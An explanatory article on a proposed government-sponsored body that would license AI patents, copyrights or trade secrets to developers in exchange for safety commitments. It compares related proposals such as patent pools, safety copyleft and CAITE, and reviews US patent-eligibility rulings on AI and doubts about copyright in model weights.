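# A government-sponsored body that licenses AI intellectual property in return for safety commitments

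## What the body would do and the legal terms involved

A licensing body for AI intellectual property is a proposed institution that would own inventions, software or confidential know-how that AI developers want. It would let developers use them only in return for safety commitments, such as testing a model before release. A government would sponsor the body, for instance by paying for its first purchases, but it would be separate from the government. No published text appears to set out the whole scheme, and its parts come from separate proposals. For example, *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) suggests that AI developers could pool their patents and license them only to firms that commit to shared standards.

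Suppose, for example, that the body owns a method for training large AI models that cuts the cost of computing by a third. It charges a developer little or nothing to use the method. In return, the developer signs a licence that requires it to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model's files against theft, and report serious incidents to the body within a fixed number of days. The developer trains its models with the method and keeps the savings. If it later releases an untested model, the body can sue for damages or for an order that the developer stop using the method, depending on how the body drafted the licence. A developer that dislikes these terms can refuse them and train its models another way, at a higher cost.

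The scheme depends on a chain of six links:

1. There is valuable property, that is, something developers want and the law allows an owner to withhold.
2. The body acquires that property, or at least the right to decide who may use it.
3. The licence carries safety commitments that the developer would not otherwise have to accept.
4. The body can see a breach, even when the developer would rather hide it.
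5. The body can punish a breach severely enough that keeping the commitments is the cheaper course.
6. Firms prefer signing the licence to doing without the property.

Strength in one part of the arrangement does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent inspectors give the body no influence over developers if nobody wants to license its method. Even if every developer wants the method, the body gets only a signed promise in return unless it can find out whether licensees ran their tests.

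### Patents, copyrights and trade secrets

The intellectual property at the start of the chain could be a patent, a copyright or a trade secret. Each lets outsiders do different things without permission.

A patent is an exclusive right over an invention, which can be a product or a process such as a training method. Nobody else may commercially make, use, distribute, import or sell the invention without the owner's consent, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. The right generally lasts 20 years from the filing date. In exchange, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a person of ordinary skill in the field to replicate it. Patent offices then publish the description, in many countries about 18 months after filing, so anyone may read how the invention works, although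 the patent restricts what they do with it.

No office grants a worldwide patent, and as Calvin and Leung point out, a holder cannot use a patent from one country to sue over infringement in another. A patent from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has effect only in the United States, its territories and its possessions. A licensing body would therefore need a separate national or regional patent for each place where it wanted to control use of the method.

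An owner can also lose a patent before the 20 years are up. In the United States, the owner must pay maintenance fees 3½, 7½ and 11½ years after the grant, and the patent expires if a fee is still unpaid after a six-month grace period. A court can also revoke a patent if a challenger shows, for example, that the invention was not new. The USPTO notes that the US government may use any patented invention without the owner's permission, although it owes the owner compensation. A federal laboratory could therefore use the training method in the example without accepting any safety duties.

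Copyright is the right to control the copying and adaptation of a particular expression, such as a text, a film or the source code of a program. WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that copyright does not extend to ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts. If the body owned only the copyright in a program that carries out the training method, it could stop a developer from copying the program, but not from learning the method and writing a new program for it.

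Copyright is easier to obtain than a patent and lasts much longer. It arises automatically, without registration, in every country that belongs to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, and those countries must protect a work for at least 50 years after the author's death. For code that employees write for a company, the U.S. Copyright Office's *How Long Does Copyright Protection Last?* gives a term of 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. Copyright in software will nearly always outlast the software's usefulness. In some countries, an author can give up copyright before the term ends. National laws also permit some uses without the owner's consent, under exceptions such as quotation and, in some countries, a general "fair use" clause.

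Under the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secret law, a trade secret is information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, and that has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The law forbids acquiring the secret by theft, bribery, espionage or similar means, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of confidence. It allows reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) and independent discovery, so two companies that discover the same information separately can both hold it as a trade secret.

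Trade secret protection needs no registration and can last indefinitely, but it ends once the information becomes public. Most countries offer some legal remedy, and a World Trade Organization agreement sets minimum standards, though the strength of protection varies considerably between countries. Trade secrets are also more awkward to license than patents, according to WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets. A developer has to see the secret to judge its value, so it must sign a confidentiality agreement early in any negotiation. The licence must then require the developer to take its own steps to keep the information secret. Each additional licensee increases the risk of a leak.

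### Licences and the terms they can carry

A licence is permission, given by the owner of a right, to do something that the right would otherwise forbid. The owner keeps the property, and the two sides agree on the purpose, territory, period and payment. US law requires no particular form for a patent licence, which the USPTO describes as a contract containing whatever provisions the parties agree on. Payment is usually a royalty, which the safety commitments would replace or reduce under this scheme.

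A licence condition is a term that the permission depends on, so a licensee who breaks it infringes the owner's right. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it gives the owner only a contract claim. Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses* includes an example from a US court in which someone may make one copy of a book but may not read its last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe the copyright, while reading to the end would only breach the contract.

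Four other terms describe ways of arranging licences, or of escaping them.

A patent pool is an arrangement in which several patent holders license their patents together, to one another or to outsiders. In a typical pool, according to WIPO, the members can use all the pooled patents, outsiders can take a standard licence, and the members divide the fees. In the DVD industry, eight large patent holders, including Samsung and Toshiba, formed a group so that a manufacturer could get the licences it needed from one place. A body that gathered AI patents from several owners could work similarly, with the same safety commitments in every licence.

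Copyleft, an idea from free software, is a licensing method that lets others reuse a work only if they pass on the same terms with whatever they build from it. If a programmer gives up all rights in a program, anyone can modify it and sell the result as a closed product, leaving later users without the freedom the programmer intended. Copyleft requires all modified and extended versions to be free as well, as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* describes. A licensing body could pass on safety duties in the same way. A company that adapted a licensed model would have to accept the testing and reporting duties itself, and impose them on anyone who adapted its version in turn.

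A grant-back is a licensing term that obliges a licensee to license its own improvements back to the owner or the pool. If a developer found a way to make the training method work on cheaper chips, the body would gain the right to use that improvement and, if the term allowed it, to offer it to other licensees. This would help keep the body's holdings up to date. In its guidance on competition law, the US Department of Justice considers an exclusive grant-back, which stops the licensee from licensing the improvement to others, more likely to harm competition than a non-exclusive one. It also warns that grant-backs can reduce a licensee's incentive to do research.

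A design-around is a lawful substitute that achieves the same result without using the protected invention. Publishing patents encourages design-arounds, since competitors can read exactly what each patent claims. The possibility of a design-around also limits the safety commitments the body can ask for. Suppose the training method saves a developer $100 million, and the developer could find an equally good substitute for $30 million. The developer would accept safety duties that cost it $20 million, but would build the substitute if they cost $40 million. Owning a patent therefore does not necessarily give the body power over the firms that might use the invention. US competition authorities do not presume that intellectual property gives its owner market power. The Department of Justice's *2017 Update of the Antitrust Guidelines for the Licensing of Intellectual Property* (2017) restated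 this principle.

### An owner's licence and a government permit

The word "licence" can mean a permit from the state or permission from an owner, and the licensing body would grant the second kind. A driving licence is a state permit, and nobody may drive on a public road without one, even in their own car. The body's licence would be more like a neighbour's permission to borrow a car. Someone who doesn't get that permission can still hire another car or take the train.

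The body's licence would bind only the developers who signed it. A firm that trained its models without the body's intellectual property would have no obligations to it, even if the firm's models were more dangerous than any licensee's. If a legislature instead required a permit to build or release a powerful AI model, the requirement would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, whatever training method they used.

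The body's licence also would not authorise anyone to release a model. The USPTO stresses that a patent gives its owner only a "right to exclude" others, not a right to use the invention, because using it may infringe somebody else's patent or break another law. A licence from the owner therefore cannot grant that right either. In a country that required permits for AI models, a developer using the body's method would need both the body's licence and the government's permit.

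A permit requirement would apply to every developer, so the case for licensing intellectual property instead has to rest on an advantage other than coverage. Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner, researchers at Texas A&M and Penn State, argue in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, so laws written for today's systems soon become obsolete, while private owners can revise the terms on which others use their work. If researchers discovered a new way for models to cause harm, a licensing body could add a test for it to the standard licence and apply it to the next developer that signed. The body could not ordinarily change existing licences without the developers' agreement, but it could grant licences for a year at a time, or require licensees from the start to follow a testing standard that the body updates.

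The indirect route also needs no new regulatory power. A government agency can impose duties on a developer only where a statute allows it, but a patent owner can already refuse permission and ask a court to stop an infringer. A body that owned the training method could therefore attach safety duties to its use under existing law, although a legislature might still have to approve the money for the purchase. Voluntary guidelines require no new power either, but a firm that ignores them faces no penalty. Schmit and Wagner criticise two US government documents for this, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their own proposal includes a quasi-governmental body with authority to fine offenders. They present their proposal as a possible complement to ordinary regulation, and suggest that regulators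 could consider a firm's compliance with its licence terms when making enforcement decisions.

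## The proposals made so far

The proposals closest to a licensing body come from academic researchers and contributors to online forums, and none covers the whole scheme. The nearest is Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE), a 2023 proposal in which one organisation enforces the licences of many developers, but the developers keep their intellectual property.

### A patent pool with conditions of entry

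In the patent pool that Calvin and Leung describe, AI developers would contribute patents they already own, so nobody would have to buy them. Large technology companies often collect patents so they can countersue rivals that sue them, a stand-off that Suzanne Michel, a patent lawyer at Google, compared to nuclear deterrence. A pool would remove much of that threat among its members, which would also give developers a selfish reason to join.

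The pool could require both its members and outside licensees to follow the shared standards. Any patent owner can already do something similar alone. For example, a company that objects to autonomous weapons can refuse to license its patents to firms that make them. If a pool refused, those firms would lose access to every member's patents.

Companies attach conditions to patent licences, though usually to protect themselves. Google lets others use a set of its patents if they promise not to sue Google over patents. Facebook tried to add a similar term to the licence for React, its popular open-source software, so that users who sued Facebook over patents would lose their licences. According to Calvin and Leung, it dropped the plan after a backlash from developers. Developers could also resist a licensing body's safety terms if they had other software to use.

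A pool's refusals would also carry a legal risk, and Calvin and Leung warn that members would need to be careful not to break antitrust law (the US term for competition law). A single firm can usually turn away a customer without raising many legal questions, but a group of competitors that turns away another competitor looks more like a boycott, even if the stated reason is safety. A licensing body with no AI products of its own would have less to gain from keeping a firm out, although AI companies with seats on its board might still want to.

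Calvin and Leung present the pool as one of three possible futures for AI patents, but do not specify its standards or say how it would check that firms met them. Companies have since started to pool AI patents for other reasons. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first ever patent licensing group* reports that Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft have formed the Shared AI License Foundation. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) lists the foundation's goals as fewer legal disputes and faster development.

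In *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, Carlson (2019) proposes a stricter arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. People who had signed a set of principles for ethical AI would control access to the algorithms most critical for building AGI. A developer might need the consent of two-thirds or all of the signatories, and would have to show a record of safety testing that met certain standards. Software on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, would check these conditions and log each use of an algorithm.

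The log gives Carlson a way to detect breaches, which the patent pool lacks. But it would cover only use inside the system, so it would not record a developer's use of an algorithm copied onto its own computers. Carlson wants private parties to run the arrangement because state licensing is open to corruption and special interests, and predicts that states will seize control of AI intellectual property unless scientists and companies set up their own system.

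### A copyleft licence for safety practices

*A Viral License for AI Safety*, by Vendrov and Kozak, proposes a licence modelled on the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence. Like the GPL, it would spread to derived works, but it would require them to be something like "audited by an AI safety organisation" instead of "free".

Their argument depends on the fact that most AI researchers build on existing code and, increasingly, on models that somebody else has trained. Nearly all of this material carries permissive licences that impose very few conditions on the user. If most of it carried a safety licence instead, whoever built the first AGI would probably have used some of it and therefore accepted the licence's duties. Nobody would need to acquire any intellectual property, since each author would keep the copyright and choose the licence.

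Vendrov and Kozak list several clauses that the licence might contain:

- Before releasing a model, a developer shows it to an outside safety researcher. Alternatively, the developer gives a week's notice and describes the model's workings and results, without publishing the code or the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training).
- The developer accepts an external audit.
- The developer follows a fixed list of practices, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
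- A company that becomes extremely successful gives away part of its earnings.
- A developer stops competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI, and helps it instead. OpenAI's charter contains a promise like this.

They would add broad principles, such as respect for human rights, but keep them clearly separate from the enforceable clauses. One reader of the post doubted that anyone could write such principles clearly enough for a company's lawyer to judge whether the company was obeying them. Vendrov and Kozak acknowledge that the audit clause is hard to carry out until an auditing organisation exists.

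Updating the terms is harder still. The GPL's "or any later version" clause lets users follow a newer version of the licence but doesn't require them to. Suppose the first version of a safety licence required red-teaming, and the second added a test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer who found the new test burdensome could stay with the first version. Vendrov and Kozak therefore consider a stricter clause that would apply the latest version to code licensed under any earlier one. They expect this to deter developers, perhaps enough to make the licence impractical, because a company would be agreeing to rules that had not yet been written. A single owner could instead grant one-year licences, which thousands of separate copyright holders could not easily do.

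A second reader argued that the idea would fail, citing the history of the GPL. This reader wrote that large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write their own closed versions when they need the same function. Google would let such a licence into its private code only if the software were extremely good and very hard to reproduce, and the big technology firms have the engineers and data to reproduce most things.

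Vendrov replied that the GPL is close to the worst case for a company because it prevents the company from keeping software proprietary, whereas most of the proposed safety clauses would add only a small overhead. The exception was the updating clause, which might give a third party too much control over a company's future. The reader accepted that the objection had been too general.

That reply deals with the cost of accepting the licence, but a developer will also consider the cost of a substitute, which AI has been lowering. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that sufficiently capable AI systems can rewrite licensed source code into equivalent code without the original obligations, and concludes that copyleft has no effective defence. If a rewrite costs almost nothing, a developer may choose it to avoid even a small overhead. The licence may work better for trained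 models than for code, since replacing a model can mean paying for the training again. Licence terms could also apply to the training data. *The case for contextual copyleft* (2026) proposes a licence that extends from open-source code to the generative models trained on it, although its purpose is to promote open-source AI rather than safety testing.

Vendrov and Kozak suggest that a committee of respected people from AI safety and policy decide whether a developer has broken the licence. The committee might use an automated benchmark to avoid judging each case by hand. If that failed, an author could sue. Vendrov and Kozak are fairly optimistic about the courts, which have made large companies comply with the GPL and pay damages, but they note that a lawsuit would not deter a state. After a very serious breach, the licence might require every participant to suspend publication of work that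 builds on the licensed code. The post leaves the cost of lawsuits to a future organisation with the resources to bring them.

### Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement

CAITE puts that organisation at the centre. Schmit, Wagner and Megan Doerr of Sage Bionetworks presented it in the journal *Science*. It combines copyleft, which often lacks enforcement, with the methods of a "patent troll", a firm that collects intellectual property rights and makes money by suing. In *Undark*, Schmit and Wagner call the result a "troll for good".

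Power Systems Design's *A Way to Govern Ethical use of Artificial Intelligence Without Hindering Advancement* (2023) describes the licence and the transfer of enforcement rights, and the Undark article fills in what the enforcer would do. Together they give the following steps:

1. A developer releases a model or a training dataset under an ethical-use licence. The licence forbids certain uses and requires users to follow a code of conduct. For example, companies might have to disclose the risks of their AI applications, label deepfakes (realistic fake videos or images), and report any bias they discover.
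2. Anyone who makes a new model or dataset from the original must license it on the same terms.
3. The licence assigns the right to enforce it to a third party, the "CAITE host". Because many developers use the same licence, the host collects enforcement rights over a large body of models and data.
4. The host issues guidance on appropriate uses and helps developers adopt new standards. It also encourages whistleblowing, and treats users leniently if they report their own problems.
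5. When someone breaks the terms, the host can impose a financial penalty or report violations of consumer protection law. It can also issue warnings about a harmful model or dataset, or recall it.

A hospital might adapt a CAITE model to rank patients by urgency, then discover that it ranks older patients too low. Without a promise of leniency, the hospital might stay silent for fear of a lawsuit. Under CAITE, it could report the fault and expect leniency, and the host could warn everyone else who relied on the model.

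This would help somewhat with detecting breaches, which the patent pool and the copyleft licence barely address. It should work best for faults that a user finds by accident. A company that deliberately skipped a safety test to save time would have much less reason to come forward, unless it expected an employee to report it first.

The host's power to punish is less certain. As a private organisation, it could penalise only those who had accepted the licence, and would need to sue anyone who refused to pay. Behavioural-use licences, which *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) advocates, already contain similar restrictions. But when *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) appeared, model creators had not tried to enforce their restrictions legally, despite having what the paper calls "perfect test cases".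 The paper considers the legal basis for enforcement a bigger problem than the expense, since the companies can afford lawyers.

Schmit and Wagner call the host "quasi-governmental", but it would have looser ties to government than the licensing body. AI developers would designate a non-governmental organisation as the host, and it would be accountable to them. According to Power Systems Design, Schmit and Wagner think this could increase trust in the host and make enforcement more flexible. But firms would also be helping to choose their own regulator, and they might prefer a lenient one. Schmit and Wagner don't specify who would make up the host or where it would reside. They leave the ethical standards to a community that would include both people affected by AI and those who build it.

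It is also unclear whether enough developers would join. Schmit and Wagner argue in Undark that as more developers license their models and data through CAITE, firms outside it will struggle to survive without the shared resources. This may be true if CAITE becomes large and successful, but a firm that stayed out at the start would lose almost nothing, and a company that trains its own models on its own data might never need the shared ones. The host could end up policing small companies that depend on shared models while the largest developers stayed outside. Schmit and Wagner recognise that CAITE needs a large part of the AI community to take part, as well as funding for pilots and possibly government incentives. They expect industry to prefer it to the slower and stricter regulation that governments might otherwise impose.

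If a government bought a few valuable models or datasets and released them under the CAITE licence, developers would have a reason to join early. CAITE would then closely resemble the licensing body, but its terms would also need to change. The duties that Schmit and Wagner mention mostly concern bias, deepfakes and the disclosure of risks, and a developer could meet all of them without testing a new model for dangerous abilities.

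### Compulsory sharing among approved developers

A government could also make sharing between AI developers mandatory. In one model, a regulator would publish standards and require developers that met them to share their code and other technical knowledge with one another. Developers that fell short would get no access.

The model is meant to avoid the dangers of both open and closed development. If developers publish powerful systems openly, reckless or malicious people can use them. If they keep the systems closed, a few companies may gain enormous power. Limited sharing would give the technology only to competent organisations. It might also slow a race between them, because a company would gain less by rushing if it had to share its breakthroughs with approved competitors. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a partial precedent. It inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries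 use nuclear technology peacefully, but it does not distribute private companies' technology.

Sceptics can reply that this amounts to nationalisation. If companies cannot keep what they invent or decide who uses it, they have little prospect of profit, and most of the remaining developers would be government departments and non-profit organisations. The regulator would also concentrate power more than closed development does, because under closed development anyone may write a system and decide who gets it. A defender could answer that the regulator need not be a government department. Professional bodies, civil society groups and international organisations could share control of it, and it could let companies profit from some uses of AI. The strength of this answer depends on who appoints the regulator and how much profit it allows, and the model leaves both open.

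Unlike the licensing body, a regulator with powers of compulsion would not have to buy valuable property or persuade anyone to sign a licence. However, it would need a statute giving it very wide powers, and a government that could pass such a statute could also require safety testing directly.

### Patents that keep a technology off the market

An owner can also use a patent to stop a technology altogether. *Patent Trolling to Save the World* suggests that people who fear a technology could invent it first, patent it, and sue anyone who used it. Its example is FlashAttention, a technique that speeds up transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. According to the proposal, if an activist had patented FlashAttention and refused all licences, AI would have been slower and less profitable, and fewer researchers would be working on dangerous capabilities.

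Most people who worry about a technology could not invent it themselves, so the author also proposes a non-profit organisation that buys patents. Inventors would apply to the organisation and explain why their inventions were both profitable and harmful. Those who shared its aims might sell at a discount. The organisation would then sue infringers. This proposal describes more explicitly than the other voluntary ones how an organisation could obtain property from outsiders.

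The author admits to knowing little about patent law and lists several limits to the proposal. Software may not qualify for a patent, and a patent might expire before the technology became dangerous. Some countries exempt research from infringement. AI companies are also secretive, so they might use the invention without anyone noticing.

A more ambitious activist might try to patent every conceivable design for AGI, in every country that grants patents, and refuse to license each design until somebody had shown that it was safe. This could backfire badly. A government that ignored patents could learn from the published designs. The patents would slow only law-abiding developers, which might make a reckless group more likely to reach AGI first. Developers might also compete to surpass the patented designs, or fall back on inferior, unpatented ones that could be less safe.

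The disclosure objection also led *Patent Trolling to Save the World* to abandon the idea for AI. A reader pointed out that large technology companies defend themselves against patent suits by building their own portfolios, so a campaign of activist lawsuits could push AI companies to patent, and therefore reveal, inventions that they now keep secret. The author agreed that this made activist patenting an unproductive strategy against extinction risk from AI, but remained interested in using it elsewhere, such as in animal welfare.

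The author may have conceded too much. A patent portfolio deters a rival that makes products, because the rival can be countersued. An activist organisation makes no products, and Calvin and Leung note that this is why patent trolls can sue without fear of reprisal. AI companies would still have some motive to disclose their ideas, since publishing an idea could stop the activists from patenting it.

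Money is another obstacle. The same reader thought the organisation would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI companies changed their behaviour. A different reader suggested the cheaper approach of patenting many speculative ideas without doing the research, since the US patent office does not ask for proof that an invention works. But a patent application must describe the invention in full, which limits how speculative the ideas can be.

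A licensing body could avoid some of these problems by buying patents on methods that are already public, since the purchase would reveal nothing new. The body would also offer developers a lawful way to use each method, so they would have less reason to hide their use or settle for a worse design.

### The proposals compared

The table sets these proposals beside the licensing body.

| Proposal | Property held | Who holds it | What it demands | Who enforces it | Voluntary or compulsory |
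|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent pool | Patents | Member companies | Shared standards, still unspecified | The pool, by refusing licences or membership | Voluntary |
| Blockchain-controlled access | Critical AGI algorithms | Private developers, with signatories controlling access | A safety-testing record and declared ethical principles | Signatories and automated contracts | Voluntary |
| Safety copyleft | Copyright in code and models | Each author | Audits, review before release and set safety practices | A committee, then the courts | Voluntary |
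| CAITE | Rights in models and datasets | Each developer, with enforcement rights passing to the host | A code of conduct and limits on use | The CAITE host | Voluntary |
| Compulsory sharing | Code and technical knowledge | Approved developers | The regulator's standards, and sharing with other approved developers | The regulator | Compulsory |
| Activist patents | Patents on harmful inventions | An inventor or non-profit organisation | That nobody use the invention | The owner, through the courts | Inventors choose whether to sell; users cannot get a licence |
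| Licensing body | Patents, copyrights or trade secrets | The body | Safety commitments such as testing and incident reports | The body, through the courts | Voluntary |

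## What patents and copyrights in AI can control

The scheme first needs property that developers want and that the law lets an owner withhold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have their own researchers, code and data, so they could replace almost anything the body withheld. Patents on training methods come closest to covering something they need, but US courts may strike such patents down, and a developer can often find another method. Copyright gives the body even less control, because it protects code, which a developer can rewrite, and probably does not protect a model's weights.

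### Which AI inventions qualify for a patent

US patent law covers any new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. The courts make exceptions for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. AI methods often run into the exception for abstract ideas because they consist largely of mathematics.

Since the Supreme Court decided *Alice v. CLS Bank* in 2014, courts have applied this exception in two steps. They first ask whether the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers, amount to an abstract idea. For software, this usually depends on whether the claims describe a specific improvement in what computers can do or merely use a computer as a tool. If the claims do amount to an abstract idea, courts then look for an "inventive concept" that adds significantly more to it, and running the idea on an ordinary computer does not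 qualify.

The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, applied this test to routine machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025). Recentive owned four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which programmes a broadcaster shows in each region. In its opinion, reprinted in Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the court noted that the patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique" and that the company did not claim to have invented a better one. Recentive argued that it had worked out how to retrain its models and update the schedules as new data arrived. The court answered that all machine learning involves repeated training and adjustment, and held the patents ineligible.

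Later decisions followed the same reasoning. In February 2026, Amazon defeated a patent on applying an established AI technique, case-based reasoning, to questions written in ordinary language. The owner argued that nobody had done this before, but Dyk (2026), in *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc*, replied that novelty is a separate requirement. In July the court rejected claims that required a neural network to learn from more than 1,000 labelled dental images. According to Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*, the judges considered training on data from a particular field to be conventional. Neither ruling binds future panels, but the Supreme Court has so far declined to intervene. It refused to hear Recentive's appeal in December 2025, and Brachmann (2026), in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*,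 reports two more refusals on 16 November 2026.

A licensing body would lose little under these rules, even if they leave a vast range of AI inventions unprotected, as Recentive Analytics argued in its petition. Recentive reasoned that much of the creative work lies in adapting known techniques to new problems. But a patent on scheduling football broadcasts gives its owner no control over a company that builds general-purpose models. The body would want patents on methods that make the models themselves cheaper or more capable, and the Federal Circuit limited its holding to patents that disclose no such improvement.

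The US patent office has since accepted a method of this kind in *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025). The application was Google's, according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025). When a neural network learns a new task, it often gets worse at earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Crowell & Moring's *More Than Math*, Google's method trains a model on one task, works out how important its parameters are, and then adjusts them for a second task while protecting performance on the first.

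An appeals panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but held them eligible because the claimed method improved how the model itself operates. The panel also accepted that the method saves storage and simplifies the system. The office made the decision a precedent in November and added it to its examiners' manual in December. The decision did not give Google a patent, because the panel left in place a separate finding that the invention was obvious.

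In the earlier example of a training method that cuts computing costs by a third, a claim to "training a model at lower cost" would probably fail because it names a result without explaining how to reach it. A claim that set out which parameters to update at each stage, and how to choose them, would have a better chance. The application would also need to describe the invention in enough detail for a specialist to recognise the improvement, and the claim would have to include the steps that produce that improvement, as Kim explained in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), a memo to examiners.

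Those steps help a method claim survive in court, but they also make it easier for rivals to avoid, because a developer normally infringes the claim only by performing every step in it.

The patent office may also grant patents that the courts later reject. Law360's *USPTO's New Patentability Focus Helps Emerging Tech* reports that the office's appeal board has doubled the rate at which it overturns eligibility rejections. But the courts do not have to follow the office's guidance, and *Patent Eligibility Faces Widening Gap Between USPTO, Courts* (Vakil and Wray, 2026) suggests that they may view AI patents less favorably than the office does.

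A developer could therefore ignore the body's licence, wait for a lawsuit and ask the court to reject the patent before trial. Fox won at the start of its case. The defendant in the dental case won after a limited exchange of evidence, under a procedure in which each side picked one claim for an early ruling. The body should judge a patent by how well it would stand up in court, and treat the grant as only weak evidence that it would.

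The body would have many AI patents to choose from. Microsoft held the most US machine-learning patents between 2000 and 2015, according to Calvin and Leung, who also list Amazon, Google, IBM, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent as prolific holders. More recent figures, which Recentive cited to the Supreme Court, suggest that China has led the United States in AI patents every year since 2021 and granted more than twice as many in 2023.

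These totals are a poor guide to who controls the field. Calvin and Leung found that large companies were patenting AI techniques aggressively while sharing many of them freely. In 2014, Google, Amazon and Facebook asked the Supreme Court to make abstract software patents harder to get, calling them "a plague on computer-related industries". Developers are used to building on one another's published techniques without paying, and a licensing body that enforced its patents would disrupt that.

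### How a developer can get around a patent

Patents have a great advantage over copyright and trade secrets because independent discovery is usually no defence. If a developer's own researchers came up with the body's patented training method without seeing the patent, the developer would still need a licence. It could avoid needing one mainly by training in a country where the patent doesn't apply, waiting for the patent to expire, or using a different method.

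If the body's patents do not cover every important country, a developer can avoid them by training its models in a country they do not cover. The body may be unable to fill these gaps later, because a patent published in one country counts as evidence elsewhere that the invention is no longer new. If the inventor filed only in the United States and the body bought the patent years later, it could not normally obtain European or Chinese patents on the same method.

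A company could train its model in a country where the licensing body has no patent and sell access to American customers. US law restricts imports of products made abroad with a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers physical goods and not information. A file of model weights would probably count as information, so the body might have no claim over the finished model.

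Waiting can work because patents are slow to enforce compared with how quickly AI methods change. A patent's 20-year term will outlast the usefulness of most training methods, but the owner cannot sue until the patent office grants the patent, and a lawsuit may then take years. Rensselaer's case against Amazon began in 2018 and reached its appeal ruling in 2026. Even a training method in wide demand could become obsolete during a case that long.

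The Google application in *Desjardins* shows how a developer might avoid a patent by using a different method. Suppose Google obtained a patent on its claims, and a rival wanted to teach a model to write legal documents without making it worse at programming. The rival could mix some of the old programming examples into the new legal training data, or freeze the original model and add a small set of new parameters for legal work. Neither method requires measuring the importance of each parameter, as Google's claims do, so both would probably avoid the patent.

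Frontier developers already have their old training data, so mixing some of it in would cost them relatively little. A licensing body that owned the patent could therefore demand only light safety duties.

A patent on a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, can have the same weakness. The transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2017 had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output. OpenAI's GPT models kept only the decoder. If a patent's claims required both parts, their literal wording would not cover a decoder-only model, although US courts sometimes extend claims to close equivalents. The owner could file separate claims for each variation, but would have to think of each one before somebody else published it.

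Some inventions may be hard to replace, and patents on those would be the most useful to the body. Identifying them in advance would be difficult, because developers have little reason to look for an alternative to a method while it is free to use. The body may learn how hard a method is to replace only after it starts charging for the method or attaching conditions to its use.

### Inventions made by AI

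Using AI to discover training methods would be cheaper for a licensing body than buying other people's patents, but US law accepts only humans as inventors. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI Assisted Inventions* explains that AI can play a significant part in the work, but that a patent still depends on a meaningful human contribution.

It is unclear how large that contribution must be. In 2024 the patent office suggested that people who designed or trained an AI system to solve a particular problem might qualify as inventors of its solution, but that merely owning or overseeing the system would not be enough. The office has since replaced that guidance with a new version, which still requires a human inventor.

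Europe and China take a similar position. The European Patent Office refused two applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, ruling that an inventor must be a person. China's examination guidelines also require a human inventor.

The body could still own patents on discoveries that its staff made with the help of AI. The staff would be the named inventors and would transfer their rights to the body, as employees of technology companies do. The body would need records of what each person contributed, because a developer could challenge the patent by arguing that the AI had made the invention. If someone asked a model for a cheaper training method and it produced a complete answer, probably nobody could patent the result.

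This rule could leave the body with less intellectual property to license as AI does more of the research. Anyone who finds an unpatentable method must either publish it, which lets everyone use it, or keep it secret. Doubts about patents already push companies towards secrecy. Recentive's petition cites IBM's statement that uncertainty over what can be patented would force IBM to rely more on trade secrets and copyright.

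### Copyright in code and model weights

Since a developer can lawfully rewrite code, copyright would be more useful to the body if it covered model weights, which are much harder to replace. But the law may not treat weights as anyone's property.

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford set out the case against ownership in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. They consider several ways in which a company might claim copyright in a model, and find problems with each:

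- **Authorship.** US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an AI with someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits training. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of individual numbers.
- **Function.** Even if a human did count as the author, copyright does not protect procedures. The weights are the instructions by which a model turns an input into an output, so a court may regard them as purely functional.
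- **Data inside the model.** A company might call its model a database of the training data, or point to passages that the model has memorised. But most of that data belongs to other people, and AI companies tend to argue in court that memorisation is rare.

Scholars of Canadian and EU law have raised similar doubts. If they are right, a licence for model weights is much weaker than one for ordinary software. The owner could not sue for infringement and would have to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.

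In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it eventually gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. A licensing body whose model weights leaked could face the same problem, and people who downloaded unofficial copies would not have agreed to test the model or report incidents.

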